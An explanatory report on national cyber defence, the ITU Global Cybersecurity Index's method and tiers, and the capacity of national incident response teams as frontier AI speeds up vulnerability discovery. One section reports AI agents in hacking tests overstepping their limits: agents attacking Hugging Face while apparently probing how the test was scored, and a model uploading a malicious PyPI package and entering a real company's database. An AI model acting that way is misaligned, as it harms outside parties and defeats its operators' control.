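# National differences in cyber defence and in access to frontier AI

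## What national cyber defence consists of, and how AI changes it

National cyber defence means keeping a country's computer systems running and its data secure when someone attacks them. Most of this work happens outside government. Hospitals, banks, power companies and ministries each run their own systems, often on software from foreign suppliers. Governments set rules, run a few specialist teams, pass on warnings and help victims recover. A country's cyber defence capacity, meaning its ability to prevent, detect, contain and recover from attacks, therefore depends on a great many organisations doing fairly routine jobs on time.

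Many of those jobs concern software flaws, or vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that let an outsider make a program do something its makers never intended. Attackers also use other methods, such as stolen passwords and deceptive emails. But following a flaw from start to finish is the easiest way to see who does what, and where frontier AI (the most capable general AI models at a given time) has begun to change the work.

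### The life of a software flaw

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a pilot in which nine government organisations used frontier models to search public code for flaws. One flaw, found in 2026, was in a public online repository holding the code for an important British government digital service. When somebody commented on a proposed change to the code, an automated script could copy text from the comment into a command and run it. An outsider could therefore use a comment to run commands on the machine behind the script, and perhaps steal the access keys stored there. The organisations repaired all the critical flaws and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

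This flaw was simple to handle because the government ran the code and could repair it. Handling a flaw in a commercial product involves more parties. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* describes the usual process. CERT/CC is a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, and CVD stands for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of telling a product's maker about a flaw before telling the public.

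Someone first has to find the flaw, whether an academic, a security company, the maker's own testers or a criminal. Frontier models have made this search much cheaper, and attackers with comparable models can run the same search as defenders. Participants in the British pilot recorded 407 findings in a month and spent £13,000 on tokens, the units of text by which AI developers charge. That is about £32 per finding, excluding staff time, although the teams already knew about some of the weaknesses and had other protections in place. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 organisations with early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the start of June.

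An honest finder then reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company or volunteer group that maintains the product. Sometimes a coordinator steps in, for example when one flaw affects many products. In many countries the coordinator is the national incident response team (CIRT, also called CERT or CSIRT), which also receives reports of attacks, warns others and helps with repair. The vendor and any coordinator check that the flaw is real and decide how urgent it is. AI has strained this step because models produce candidate flaws far faster than people can check them. One British team had a person review every line that its AI agents flagged, and Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck in cybersecurity is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. Attackers avoid this delay because they need only one working flaw and don't report it.

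Next the vendor writes and tests a fix, or patch. Most countries have little influence over this step because the makers of the most widely used software are based in a handful of countries. AI models help with patching, and many of Anthropic's partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release.

Once the patch is ready, the vendor publishes an advisory, and the finder and coordinator may do so too. Publication tells defenders that they need the patch, but it also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong. A capable model can speed up that comparison. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), by the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), says that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.

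The patch protects nobody until the organisations that run the product install it. The delay between a patch's release and its installation is called the patch lag. A phone may update itself overnight, while a water company may have to wait for a planned shutdown before it updates the computers that control its pumps. Every country has to install its own patches, in thousands of separate places, and the work is growing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, told organisations to get ready for a wave of patches that will fix decades of neglected faults.

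CERT/CC's route ends when the patch is installed. If an attacker gets in first, the organisation's own security staff, or a company it pays to watch its network, must detect the intrusion. The national team can then warn others who run the same product. Defenders can use AI models to automate part of the monitoring and response, while attackers can use them to move through a network with little or no human effort.

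Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, and has models attack them. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, by December, these two OpenAI models had taken over a network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. They did so without human help in every completed run, whereas OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

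The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching the network. The test therefore does not show whether alert defenders would have caught the intruder within those five hours. Many real organisations have nobody watching their networks either, so for them the simulation may be more realistic than it sounds.

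The last step is recovery, which means removing the intruder, restoring data from backups and bringing services back. The victim does most of this, often with hired specialists. A national centre can advise. The NCSC, for instance, takes incident reports and publishes separate guidance for larger organisations, small businesses and individuals. AI seems to matter less here than in the earlier steps, because a better model cannot recover a hospital's records if the hospital has no working backups.

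### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

The Five Eyes statement, which six senior officials signed on 22 June 2026, is the best-known official warning that ordinary security practice may not keep up. The officials expected frontier models to exceed what industry was planning for, and wrote that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". They advised taking systems off the internet where possible, patching faster, dealing with products that no longer receive updates, restricting who can log in to critical systems, rehearsing for incidents and using AI in defence, and acknowledged that none of this was new. The statement gives the judgement of well-informed officials but no figures, and Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) described it as light on details.

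AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published a month earlier, estimated how long each of a set of hacking tasks would take a human expert, then worked out the task length at which a given model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for the best models. By February 2026, it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

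These numbers are rough. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI timed real people on just over a third of the tasks. It also limited how much text each model could process, so the results understate what the models can do. AISI cautioned that the results do not show how the skills carry over to defended systems in the real world. Still, they support the officials' choice of months as the unit, because attacking ability has been doubling in months, and few governments can pass a law, fund an agency or train a team in that time.

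### What counts as an advanced AI threat

The phrase "advanced AI threat" covers two things here: people attacking with AI, and AI systems breaking into outside systems against their operators' intent.

People using AI to carry out attacks are the more familiar problem. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In November the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, its guidance on such attacks, after they increased that autumn.

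The risk of AI systems breaking out against their operators' intent became a practical concern in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software flaws, and had mistakenly included some impossible tasks. It meant to keep the agents (copies of a model working on their own) isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated through an internal software store, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company had not intended to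 release.

Anthropic disclosed four cases of its own between July and September, one of which dated from January. Anthropic said in a September assessment that its models had been doing hacking exercises built by an outside partner and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Anthropic judged that its models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real, but that they had kept to their assigned task and had not tried to hide what they did.

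All of these incidents happened during hacking tests, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Patching and good monitoring would help protect an organisation from a laboratory's runaway test as well as from a criminal's AI agent. Arrests and sanctions may deter people who attack with AI, but they cannot prevent a misconfigured test. Preventing one depends on how carefully a few companies isolate their models. No national measure of cyber defence separates the two threats, so a country's score cannot show whether it is better prepared for one than for the other.

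### Commitment, capacity, exposure and access to AI

Comparisons between countries often conflate four things that can vary independently. Commitment is the laws, strategies, agencies and programmes a government has set up, whether or not they work well. The Global Cybersecurity Index of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, scores countries on this. Capacity is how well a country prevents, notices and contains attacks and repairs the damage. Exposure is how many of a country's systems an attacker can reach, and how much depends on them. Access to AI is whether the country's defenders can use the most capable models.

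Suppose a government passes a law that requires hospitals to install urgent patches within two weeks. Passing the law raises the country's commitment, but its capacity rises only if the hospitals have staff who can do the work. Its exposure stays the same until someone patches a vulnerable server or takes it off the internet. The law also has no effect on whether the hospitals' security staff can use a restricted model, which its developer supplies only to approved users because of its hacking ability. A company abroad may make that decision, sometimes under orders from its own government.

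The Five Eyes officials distinguished commitment from capacity in individual organisations when they wrote, "It is not enough to have controls." Leaders also had to know that the controls would work during a real incident. Exposure also makes a country's capacity harder to judge. A country with few online services may report few attacks and still be very bad at handling them, while a highly digital country may be skilled and still be heavily attacked.

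It is unclear how much access to AI adds to cyber defence capacity. In its pilot, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that how teams organised the work mattered more than which model they used, and that many models close to the frontier did about equally well at scanning code. If that holds generally, defenders without the best model lose less than they might fear, provided they have a fairly good one and people who can act on its findings. However, the pilot covered only scanning, and in AISI's attack tests one model had no successes while the next succeeded every time.

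A country can also have access to frontier models and hardly use them. In pre-AI defences, people use conventional tools to find, judge and repair flaws at human speed. Such defences can be strong, and some of the best-protected organisations in the world worked this way until very recently. Defences can also be partly pre-AI. In the British pilot, AI did much of the finding, while people checked the results and sent them through the usual repair process. A ministry that scans its code with the latest model every night but approves patches at a monthly meeting still repairs its systems as slowly as before.

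### Reliability and validity

All four quantities are hard to measure, and a measure of them can be unreliable or invalid. A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when somebody repeats it or another assessor applies it. A score is unreliable if one assessor gives a national strategy 80 points and another gives the same strategy 55. A measure is valid if it tracks what it is meant to measure. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre gave an example from AI testing, where a model with a high benchmark score will not necessarily find and fix real flaws. A measure can be reliable without being valid. Assessors could all agree on how many cybersecurity laws a country has passed, but the count would not show how long its hospitals take to install a patch.

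## The Global Cybersecurity Index: what governments report about themselves

Almost every country has a score in the Global Cybersecurity Index (GCI), which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) launched in 2015. The latest edition, ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024), covers 193 member states and the State of Palestine, and scores each from 0 to 100. The index assesses only commitment to cybersecurity, but governments pay attention to the results, and some have written measures from it into their national plans.

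### How ITU collects and checks the answers

ITU began work on the 2024 edition in March 2023 by asking each government to name a focal point, who would gather information from ministries and other bodies and fill in an online questionnaire. According to ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024 Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), 172 governments named a focal point and 152 sent in a questionnaire. For the 42 countries that didn't send one, ITU staff drafted the answers from public sources and asked the government to correct them. If a government didn't respond, ITU scored the draft as it stood.

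The questionnaire has 83 questions, of which 82 count towards the score. Each asks whether a measure exists, with the possible answers "yes", "partial or in progress" and "no". According to the reference model for the *Global Cybersecurity Index*, ITU chose fixed answers to keep opinion out of the assessment and to make it quicker. The questions fall under 20 indicators, which ITU groups into five pillars.

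| Pillar | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Legal | Cybercrime law; cybersecurity regulation |
| Technical | National incident response team; response teams for particular sectors; framework for adopting security standards |
| Organisational | National strategy; responsible agency; cybersecurity metrics; child online protection |
| Capacity development | Awareness campaigns; training for professionals; education; research and development; domestic security industry; government incentives |
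| Cooperation | Bilateral agreements; multilateral agreements; mutual legal assistance; public-private partnerships; partnerships between agencies |

None of these indicators measures how quickly organisations install patches or whether they can restore systems from backups. Some are only loosely related to defending computers. For instance, the indicator for cybersecurity regulation includes rules on digital signatures and the liability of internet providers.

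Governments have to support their answers with evidence, which can be a link, a document, a photo or a video. One relevant item is enough for full marks. ITU staff open the links and read the documents to check that they are relevant. If a government supplies nothing and the staff find nothing themselves, the recommended score is zero. The staff then return the checked answers to the focal point, who can approve them or object and send new evidence. According to the web page of ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index*, this work involves more than 30,000 web addresses and 1,000 PDF files.

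### From answers to a score

A "yes" is worth 1, a "partial" 0.5 and a "no" 0. ITU multiplies each value by the weight of its question, adds up the results within a pillar and scales the total to 20 points:

Pillar score = 20 × (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ)

Here q is the value of an answer, w is the weight of the question, and n is the number of questions in the pillar. The weights within a pillar add to 1. If a pillar had only three questions, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a country that answered "yes", "partial" and "no" in that order would get 20 × (0.5 + 0.15 + 0), or 13 points. The overall score is the sum of the five pillar scores.

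The weights come from about 140 experts. ITU gave each expert a fixed number of points to divide among the items in a group, with more points for the more important items, and asked them to do this only for pillars they knew well. It then averaged their recommendations. ITU did not show governments the weights while it was collecting their answers, so that the weights would not influence the responses.

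About 90% of the experts worked for governments or regulators. Academics made up 6%, and the private sector and civil society 2% each. No single government could shift an average like this very far. But if officials tend to rate strategies and agencies above, say, practical testing, averaging won't remove that shared preference from the weights.

A country gains more points, on average, from completing a legal indicator than from completing a capacity-development indicator, such as one on training or education, because ITU gives every pillar 20 points however many indicators it contains. The two legal indicators are worth an average of 10 points each, while the six capacity-development indicators are worth an average of about 3.3.

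Because ITU adds the pillar scores together, strength in one pillar can make up for weakness in another. A country with every legal, organisational, capacity-development and cooperation measure on the list but no technical measures would score 20 on four pillars and 0 on the technical one, for a total of 80. A country with most of the measures under every pillar could score 16 on each and also total 80. Both would be in Tier 3, which runs from 55 to just under 85.

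Their defences are very different. The first country has no national incident response team to warn others when attackers start to exploit a flaw in a common product. ITU acknowledges that its method lets a high score on one component make up for a low score on another, and says it kept simple addition because people find it easier to understand. Some other indices use a geometric mean, which multiplies the components together and takes a root. That method would have given the first country an overall score of zero.

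The tier cut-offs limit how far a country can offset a low score on one pillar with high scores on the others. A country needs at least 5 of the 20 points on every pillar to reach Tier 2, which starts at 85, and at least 15 to reach Tier 1, which starts at 95. So a Tier 1 country has most of the listed measures in every area, but a Tier 2 country could in principle lack three-quarters of the technical measures by weight. ITU's description of Tier 2 refers to measures "in up to four pillars", which could give the impression that a country can skip one, but a country with no points on one pillar can score at most 80, which is too low for Tier 2.

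### Why ITU replaced ranks with tiers

Earlier editions ranked countries. In 2022, ITU's member states instructed it to use tiers instead, and the 2024 edition was the first to do so. ITU's main reason is that countries' scores often differ very little and contain some error, because they depend on how accurately a government answered and how much it engaged with ITU's follow-up questions. A ranking would turn a meaningless difference of a fraction of a point into a lead of several places. ITU also wanted to give each country a group of peers with similar scores to learn from.

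The expert group met six times to discuss where to draw the lines between tiers and produced two proposals. One set fixed cut-offs at 95, 85, 55 and 20 points. The other assigned fixed shares of countries to the tiers, with the top 10% in Tier 1, the next 20% in Tier 2, and then 25%, 25% and 20% in Tiers 3, 4 and 5. The experts preferred fixed cut-offs, and ITU's management agreed. Fixed cut-offs stay the same over time and mainly compare a country with its own past. Under fixed shares, a country could improve its score and still drop a tier because others had improved faster, which ITU feared might discourage governments. These reasons support using fixed cut-offs but don't explain why Tier 1 should start at 95 rather than 90.

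With fixed cut-offs, ITU placed 46 countries in the top tier and 14 in the bottom one, whereas fixed shares would have put about 19 in the top and 39 in the bottom. ITU also recognised that the top tier will probably become more crowded as governments adopt more of the listed measures. Tier 1 is already growing, since only 30 countries would have qualified under the same cut-offs in the previous edition, and it becomes less useful for distinguishing between countries as more of them reach it.

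Tiers also hide large differences among lower-scoring countries. A country with 56 points and one with 84 are both in Tier 3. ITU still publishes the overall and pillar scores, so readers can rebuild the old ranking, although ITU does not endorse rankings that others make.

### What the 2024 edition found

The average score was 65.7, which falls in Tier 3. The table shows the number of countries in each tier by ITU region. CIS is the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics.

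| Tier | Score | Africa | Americas | Arab States | Asia and Pacific | CIS | Europe | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Role-modelling | 95–100 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 11 | 0 | 20 | 46 |
| 2, Advancing | 85 to under 95 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 14 | 29 |
| 3, Establishing | 55 to under 85 | 15 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 49 |
| 4, Evolving | 20 to under 55 | 16 | 18 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 56 |
| 5, Building | 0 to under 20 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 14 |

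Europe has the most countries in Tier 1, but countries within a region can differ widely. The Arab States have eight countries in Tier 1, none in Tier 2 and ten in Tiers 4 and 5. In the Americas, only Brazil and the United States reached Tier 1, and just over half the countries are in Tier 4, including most of the Caribbean and Central America.

The five Tier 1 countries in ITU's Africa region are Ghana, Kenya, Mauritius, Rwanda and Tanzania. Egypt and Morocco are also in Tier 1, but ITU counts them among the Arab States. Rwanda scored 98, according to the Rwandan newspaper The New Times. Africa has improved more than any other region since the previous edition, partly because nine countries there adopted their first national cybersecurity strategies.

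Several rich countries with well-established security agencies scored lower than these five. Canada, Israel and Switzerland are in Tier 2, and New Zealand, whose cyber security agency joined the Five Eyes warning of June 2026, is in Tier 3. Rwanda's higher score shows that it has adopted more of the measures on ITU's list, by weight, than Israel has, and that a government doesn't need to be rich to do so. It doesn't show that Rwanda can repel attacks better.

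Poorer countries as a group are still behind. ITU's *Countries strengthening cybersecurity efforts, but increased action still required* (2024) reports that the average least developed country (the UN's category for the poorest and most vulnerable economies) has reached the level that many other developing countries had in 2021. That puts the group roughly one edition of the index behind. Small island states and landlocked developing countries are still short of money and staff. By the UN's lists, 12 of the 14 countries in Tier 5 are least developed countries, small island states or both, and the exceptions are North Korea and the Vatican. Some countries in these groups still reached Tier 1, including Rwanda, Tanzania and Bangladesh, which were on the least developed list at the time, and Mauritius and Singapore, which are small island states.

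Countries are strongest on the legal pillar and weakest on the capacity development and technical pillars. ITU found data protection rules in force in 151 countries, but only 123 reported training for cybersecurity professionals, and 110 had a framework for implementing security standards. Cost may explain this order, since a parliament can copy much of a data protection law from a neighbouring country, while trained staff need salaries every year and may leave for better-paid jobs abroad.

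There are similar gaps within pillars. Of the 132 countries with a national cybersecurity strategy, only 85 have one that covers all four elements ITU checked for: protection of critical infrastructure, a plan for managing the strategy over its lifetime, involvement of outside groups and an action plan. Legal measures to protect children online exist in 164 countries, but only 94 also have a strategy with current initiatives.

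Scores have risen by 27% on average since the 2020 edition. Some of the increase is real, since the number of countries with a national strategy rose from 107 to 132. But ITU also changed some questions and weights between the two editions, and it lists both changes among the reasons a country's score can move. The 27% is therefore not a clean measure of how much more governments are doing.

### How far verification answers the self-report criticism

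Critics of the index commonly object that governments are assessing themselves. The focal point who fills in the questionnaire does so on behalf of the government that ITU is scoring, and that government has an interest in a good result.

ITU's checks deal with much of this problem when the question is whether a measure exists, because a "yes" without evidence normally scores zero. Staff also found that many countries had joined, or were joining, international agreements that their own focal points didn't know about. Some errors in the raw answers evidently come from officials not knowing everything their government is doing, rather than from a wish to look good.

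ITU's staff verify measures by examining documents, which can't show whether a measure works in practice, such as whether the police enforce a cybercrime law or whether the national response team answers the phone at night. ITU says that the index does not assess the quality of measures, and its FAQ gives "A country that scores high in the GCI is more cybersecure" as an example of an incorrect statement.

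Some scores are probably too high because of the way ITU handles objections. A government can send more evidence if it thinks its score is too low, but it has little reason to object if the score is too high. Governments can't dispute one another's scores, and outside researchers can't repeat the checks because ITU keeps the evidence confidential. Scores may instead be too low for the 42 countries that did not send in a questionnaire, since staff who rely on public sources will miss programmes that a government has not publicised. A low score for one of these countries can mean that it has few measures or that it publishes little about them.

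Reliability is a separate problem, because two careful verifiers could read the same evidence differently. ITU kept its questions fairly open so that they would fit different legal and administrative systems, and accepted some ambiguity in return. It names many of the cases that gave its staff trouble:

- whether a general law that doesn't mention computers applies to a cyber offence;
- what counts as a "framework" for security standards;
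- how to compare national strategies that are still in draft;
- whether cybersecurity is a substantial part of a school curriculum;
- whether a joint statement is an "agreement" or only a signed treaty will do.

The verification team met regularly to keep its decisions consistent, but ITU acknowledges that inconsistencies may remain in such edge cases. It doesn't report how often two verifiers would reach the same result. The 82 scored questions share 100 points, or about 1.2 points each, so changing one answer from "yes" to "partial" lowers a country's score by about 0.6 points on average. Most countries would stay in the same tier, but one with 95.5 points would drop from Tier 1 to Tier 2. Tiers therefore limit the effect of small errors to countries near a cut-off, but for those countries the effect is larger than a move of a few places in a ranking.

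ITU's report also printed Sierra Leone's profile in place of El Salvador's, and the press release describes 166 countries as 92% of the total, but 166 out of 194 is 86%. Neither error suggests that the underlying scores are wrong.

The index also influences what it measures. ITU encourages governments to raise their scores and helps them draft strategies, set up response teams and run exercises, all of which can earn points. This is sensible for a development agency that wants countries to find and fill gaps, but it makes a high score weaker evidence of capacity, because a government can earn some points by publishing documents. ITU seems aware of this risk, since its report ends by urging countries to choose measures with a high impact over "surface-level documents or campaigns".

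### Old answers and the question of AI

The GCI scores available in December 2026 are based on answers from 2023 and 2024. ITU published them before the AI-run attack that Anthropic reported in 2025, and well before any model could take over one of AISI's simulated company networks. The age of the answers hardly matters for some questions, since a cybercrime law in force in 2023 probably still is. Answers about training, exercises and staffed teams go out of date faster, because such programmes can lose funding or staff within a year.

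ITU is now collecting answers for the sixth edition. In April, it sent governments its *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026), which schedules the survey from August to December 2026 and the verification of answers until June 2027. If focal points don't respond within two weeks of receiving their checked answers, ITU will go ahead without them. ITU tentatively plans to publish the report in late 2027.

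By then the newest answers will be about a year old. That is a reasonable delay for a survey of 194 countries, but at the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete would grow about sixfold in that time.

The fifth edition has no indicator for AI, so its scores can't show whether a country's defenders use AI models, or whether its government has prepared for attackers who do. The sixth edition's questionnaire, which governments are now answering, may include a question on AI. ITU's *Invitation to join the Expert Group of the sixth edition* (2026) set aside May to July 2026 for experts to discuss the questionnaire and the weights. But neither that invitation nor the one to focal points mentions AI, and ITU told the experts that it wanted to keep the questions comparable with earlier editions where possible.

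Even if it does, the answer would probably be "yes", "partial" or "no", as usual. A "yes" might establish that a government has a programme for using AI in cyber defence, but it would not show which models the programme can use or how quickly anyone repairs the flaws those models find.

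## National incident response teams: how many exist and what they can do

ITU asks governments, among other things, whether they have a national incident response team. The first response team, CERT/CC, dates from 1988, when a self-spreading program called the Morris worm caused a large outage. Most countries now have a national team, but a country that answers "yes" to ITU could have anything from a round-the-clock operation with its own malware specialists to a few officials who share an email address.

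### What a national team does in an emergency

Suppose a foreign software company announces at six in the evening that it has found a serious flaw in a product that lets staff log in to their office network from home. Hospitals and ministries across the country use the product, and attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The times in this example are illustrative, but the order of the work is fairly typical.

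In the first hour, someone at the national team has to learn of the problem. The warning may come from the company's advisory, a foreign team or a hospital that has already lost control of its systems. A team that works only office hours may not see a warning sent at six in the evening until nine the next morning, fifteen hours later. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest takeover of AISI's simulated network took about a third of that time.

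The analyst on duty then checks whether the report is true and how serious the flaw is, which can be slow. In October 2026, researchers disclosed flaws that AI had found in PHP, a programming language used in much of the web. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a team at the security company Armadin then spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which didn't work.

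Over the next few hours, the team tries to find out who is at risk. Groups that scan the internet can send it the addresses of vulnerable systems, but an address often identifies only the telecoms company that runs the network. Only that company knows which customer is using the address, so the team has to ask it to pass the warning on.

By late evening, the team should have published its own warning in the local language, with instructions for installing the patch or, if there isn't one yet, switching off the product. National teams and agencies often issue such warnings at about the same time. Otto (2026) reports in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks in every corner of the world* that the American agency CISA published a guide about AI-run attacks around the same day that Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts.

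Overnight and in the following days, the team advises victims and collects traces of the attack, such as malicious files and the addresses of the attackers' servers. It shares these with other teams so they can look for the same intruder. If one of the servers is abroad, the team has to ask its foreign counterpart or the hosting company to shut it down. It also has to keep chasing organisations that haven't installed the patch.

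A national incident response team can't give orders to most of the people it relies on. The vendor writes the patch, the operators know the customers, and foreign teams often have the best information about the attackers. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, identified lack of trust as a systemic problem, based on interviews and surveys with national teams in 12 countries. Some teams share information only in return for something, or answer a request only once the attack is spreading to their own users. Teams also lose contacts when staff change jobs. A new team in a small country has few contacts and little to trade, so it may hear about an attack late.

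A team's place in government affects how well it can do this work. In a presentation, Palacios (2025) argued that teams get better results when they are placed higher in government, because they have the power to act. Colombia's team, for example, reports to the defence ministry. But Dominioni and Hinkel found that close ties to the defence sector can make others less willing to share information, so a government that gives its team more authority this way may reduce trust in it.

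### How many countries have a team

ITU counted 139 countries with a national incident response team and 55 without in the 2024 edition of its index. Richer countries were more likely to have a team. The share was 89% among high-income countries, 70% among upper-middle-income countries, 67% among lower-middle-income countries and 46% among low-income countries.

Later counts are slightly higher. Dominioni and Hinkel list 145 states with a national team as of August 2025, and ITU's undated *National CIRT* web page gives 143. By UN region, Dominioni and Hinkel put coverage at 96% in Europe, 87% in Asia, 71% in the Americas, 59% in Africa and 43% in Oceania, where many states are small islands.

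The difference between 139 and 145 may not mean that six countries set up teams in between, because there is no agreed definition of a national team. A resolution by ITU's members, ITU (2024), uses the term for a broad set of institutions, including security operations centres, which mainly watch networks for intruders. Dominioni and Hinkel included some teams that officially serve only the government but also act as the national team, and left out countries that were still setting up a team, such as Fiji. ITU's treatment of unfinished teams is less clear. Its report describes the 139 teams as active and the other 55 countries as having no team even in progress. Since 139 and 55 add up to all 194 countries, either no country was building a team at the time, which is unlikely, or one of the descriptions is wrong.

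Building a team takes much longer than planning one. ITU has assessed whether 33 African countries are ready to host a national team, and 16 of them don't appear on Dominioni and Hinkel's list. Worldwide, ITU has completed more than 85 such assessments and established 24 teams, according to ITU slides (2026).

Membership of an international association is some evidence that a team is in touch with others. The largest association is FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. It had 566 member teams in March 2021 and has since passed 820, in more than 110 countries, according to SecurityBrief UK's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). But members include teams at companies such as Google, Airbus and Samsung, so a country can be included in FIRST's country total without having a national team in FIRST. ITU found that 98 countries belonged to FIRST or to TF-CSIRT,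 a similar European group.

Regional associations include APCERT, for Asia and the Pacific, and AfricaCERT, which GFCE's *AfricaCERT* describes as a forum for training and sharing information. ITU's report puts the number of countries that belong to a regional association at 83 in its summary and 115 in its main text, and doesn't explain the difference.

Some countries also have sector teams, which serve a single industry such as banking or energy and know its equipment better than a national team can. ITU found that sector teams are less common than national teams, especially in low-income countries and small island states, many of which are still focusing on their national team.

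Teams practise by responding to simulated attacks in drills. ITU reports that 140 countries took part in its regional drills in 2023, one more than the number with a national team. Regional drills help officials from different countries get to know each other. National drills involve the hospitals, banks and operators that would have to work together in a real emergency. At a recent drill in Ghana, FIRST and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for vulnerable systems, brought together more than 60 people from 21 institutions.

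### What the teams have to work with

None of these counts includes staff, budgets or opening hours. Dominioni and Hinkel's list includes Sudan, which was in a civil war in August 2025, but the list gives only names, so it can't show whether Sudan's team was still operating.

The best evidence on team resources in low-income and developing countries comes from *Cyber Incident Management in Low-Income Countries*, in which Hountomey, Bahsi and colleagues surveyed 16 national teams, ten of them in Africa. Only one team said it had enough resources. Eleven said shortages affected the quality of their work, and the other four said shortages limited their ability to provide services at all.

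Most of the teams had less than $50,000 a year for equipment and tools, and four of those had less than $10,000. Ten had less than $10,000 a year for training. Nearly all reported having too few staff or poorly qualified staff. Four didn't have reliable phone and email, and two didn't have reliable internet, so a hospital under attack might not be able to reach them.

The teams also rated their own services. All 16 said they coordinated the response to incidents, but only four called this service advanced. Three did no forensic analysis (examining infected machines to work out what the attacker did). Fifteen teams answered the question about coordinating the handling of software flaws, and ten of them offered only a basic service or none.

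The survey is at least four years old, and some of these teams have probably improved since. It also covers only teams that chose to answer, and teams without working email may have been less likely to do so. Even so, it shows that a country's high GCI score is a poor guide to the state of its team. ITU now places three of the participating countries, Mauritius, Egypt and Bangladesh, in Tier 1. Only one of the 16 teams surveyed had enough resources, so at least two of these three did not.

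A fair comparison with rich countries is difficult, because their teams are often part of larger agencies. Britain's, for example, is part of the NCSC, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Governments may not set a separate budget for incident response, or may not publish it if they do.

### How assessors judge a team's maturity

Assessors can better judge a team's quality by looking at how it is organised. The most common method is SIM3, the Security Incident Management Maturity Model. Hountomey and colleagues explain that it has 44 parameters in four groups (organisation, people, tools and processes) and that assessors rate each parameter from 0 to 4.

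One parameter is the team's mandate, meaning what the government has asked it to do. At level 0, nobody has addressed it. At level 1, the staff have a shared understanding of the mandate but haven't written it down. At level 2, they have written it down, and at level 3, the head of the team has formally approved it. At level 4, somebody above the team also checks it regularly.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, uses these levels to define three stages of development. A team at the basic stage needs level 3 on most organisational parameters. At the intermediate stage, it needs level 4 on several of them, including its mandate and authority, and must show progress on tools, people and processes. ENISA (2019) suggested one year to reach the basic stage, two more for the intermediate and another two for the advanced. On that schedule, a country that founded its team in 2024 would reach the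 advanced stage in 2029.

FIRST now sets minimum SIM3 levels for new members, and the Trusted Introducer, a European service that vouches for response teams, uses SIM3 to certify them. In March 2021, the Trusted Introducer had just 32 certified teams, compared with 184 it had accredited under easier rules and 177 that had only supplied basic information. These figures aren't limited to national teams.

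SIM3 is much better evidence of what teams can do than a count of them, since a team can't reach the higher levels just by existing. But it mostly shows whether a team has written down, approved and checked its procedures, and it doesn't measure how quickly the team warns a hospital. Three excellent analysts with no written procedures would get a low score but might still respond faster than a large team with approved plans. The low score would be partly fair, because the country would lose much of its ability to respond if two of them resigned.

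### When AI multiplies the reports

Private response companies had run short of people by October 2026. The head of incident response at the security company Palo Alto Networks told Sabin that investigations one consultant could once handle now needed teams of five to 20, and that even the firm's subcontractors had no spare capacity. A small country that relies on hiring outside specialists in an emergency may therefore find that none are free.

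In an example with made-up numbers, a national team can read 100 reports a week and receives 80. Half of these describe real flaws or attacks, and the rest are mistakes or duplicates. After people start using AI to find flaws and launch attacks, the team receives 240 reports a week, of which 60 are real.

The backlog grows by 140 reports a week. After four weeks, 560 reports are waiting, which is more than five weeks' work even if no new ones arrive. The team also gets less useful work done than before. If staff can't tell which reports are real until they read them, the number of real reports they deal with each week is

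real reports handled = reports read × (real reports received ÷ all reports received)

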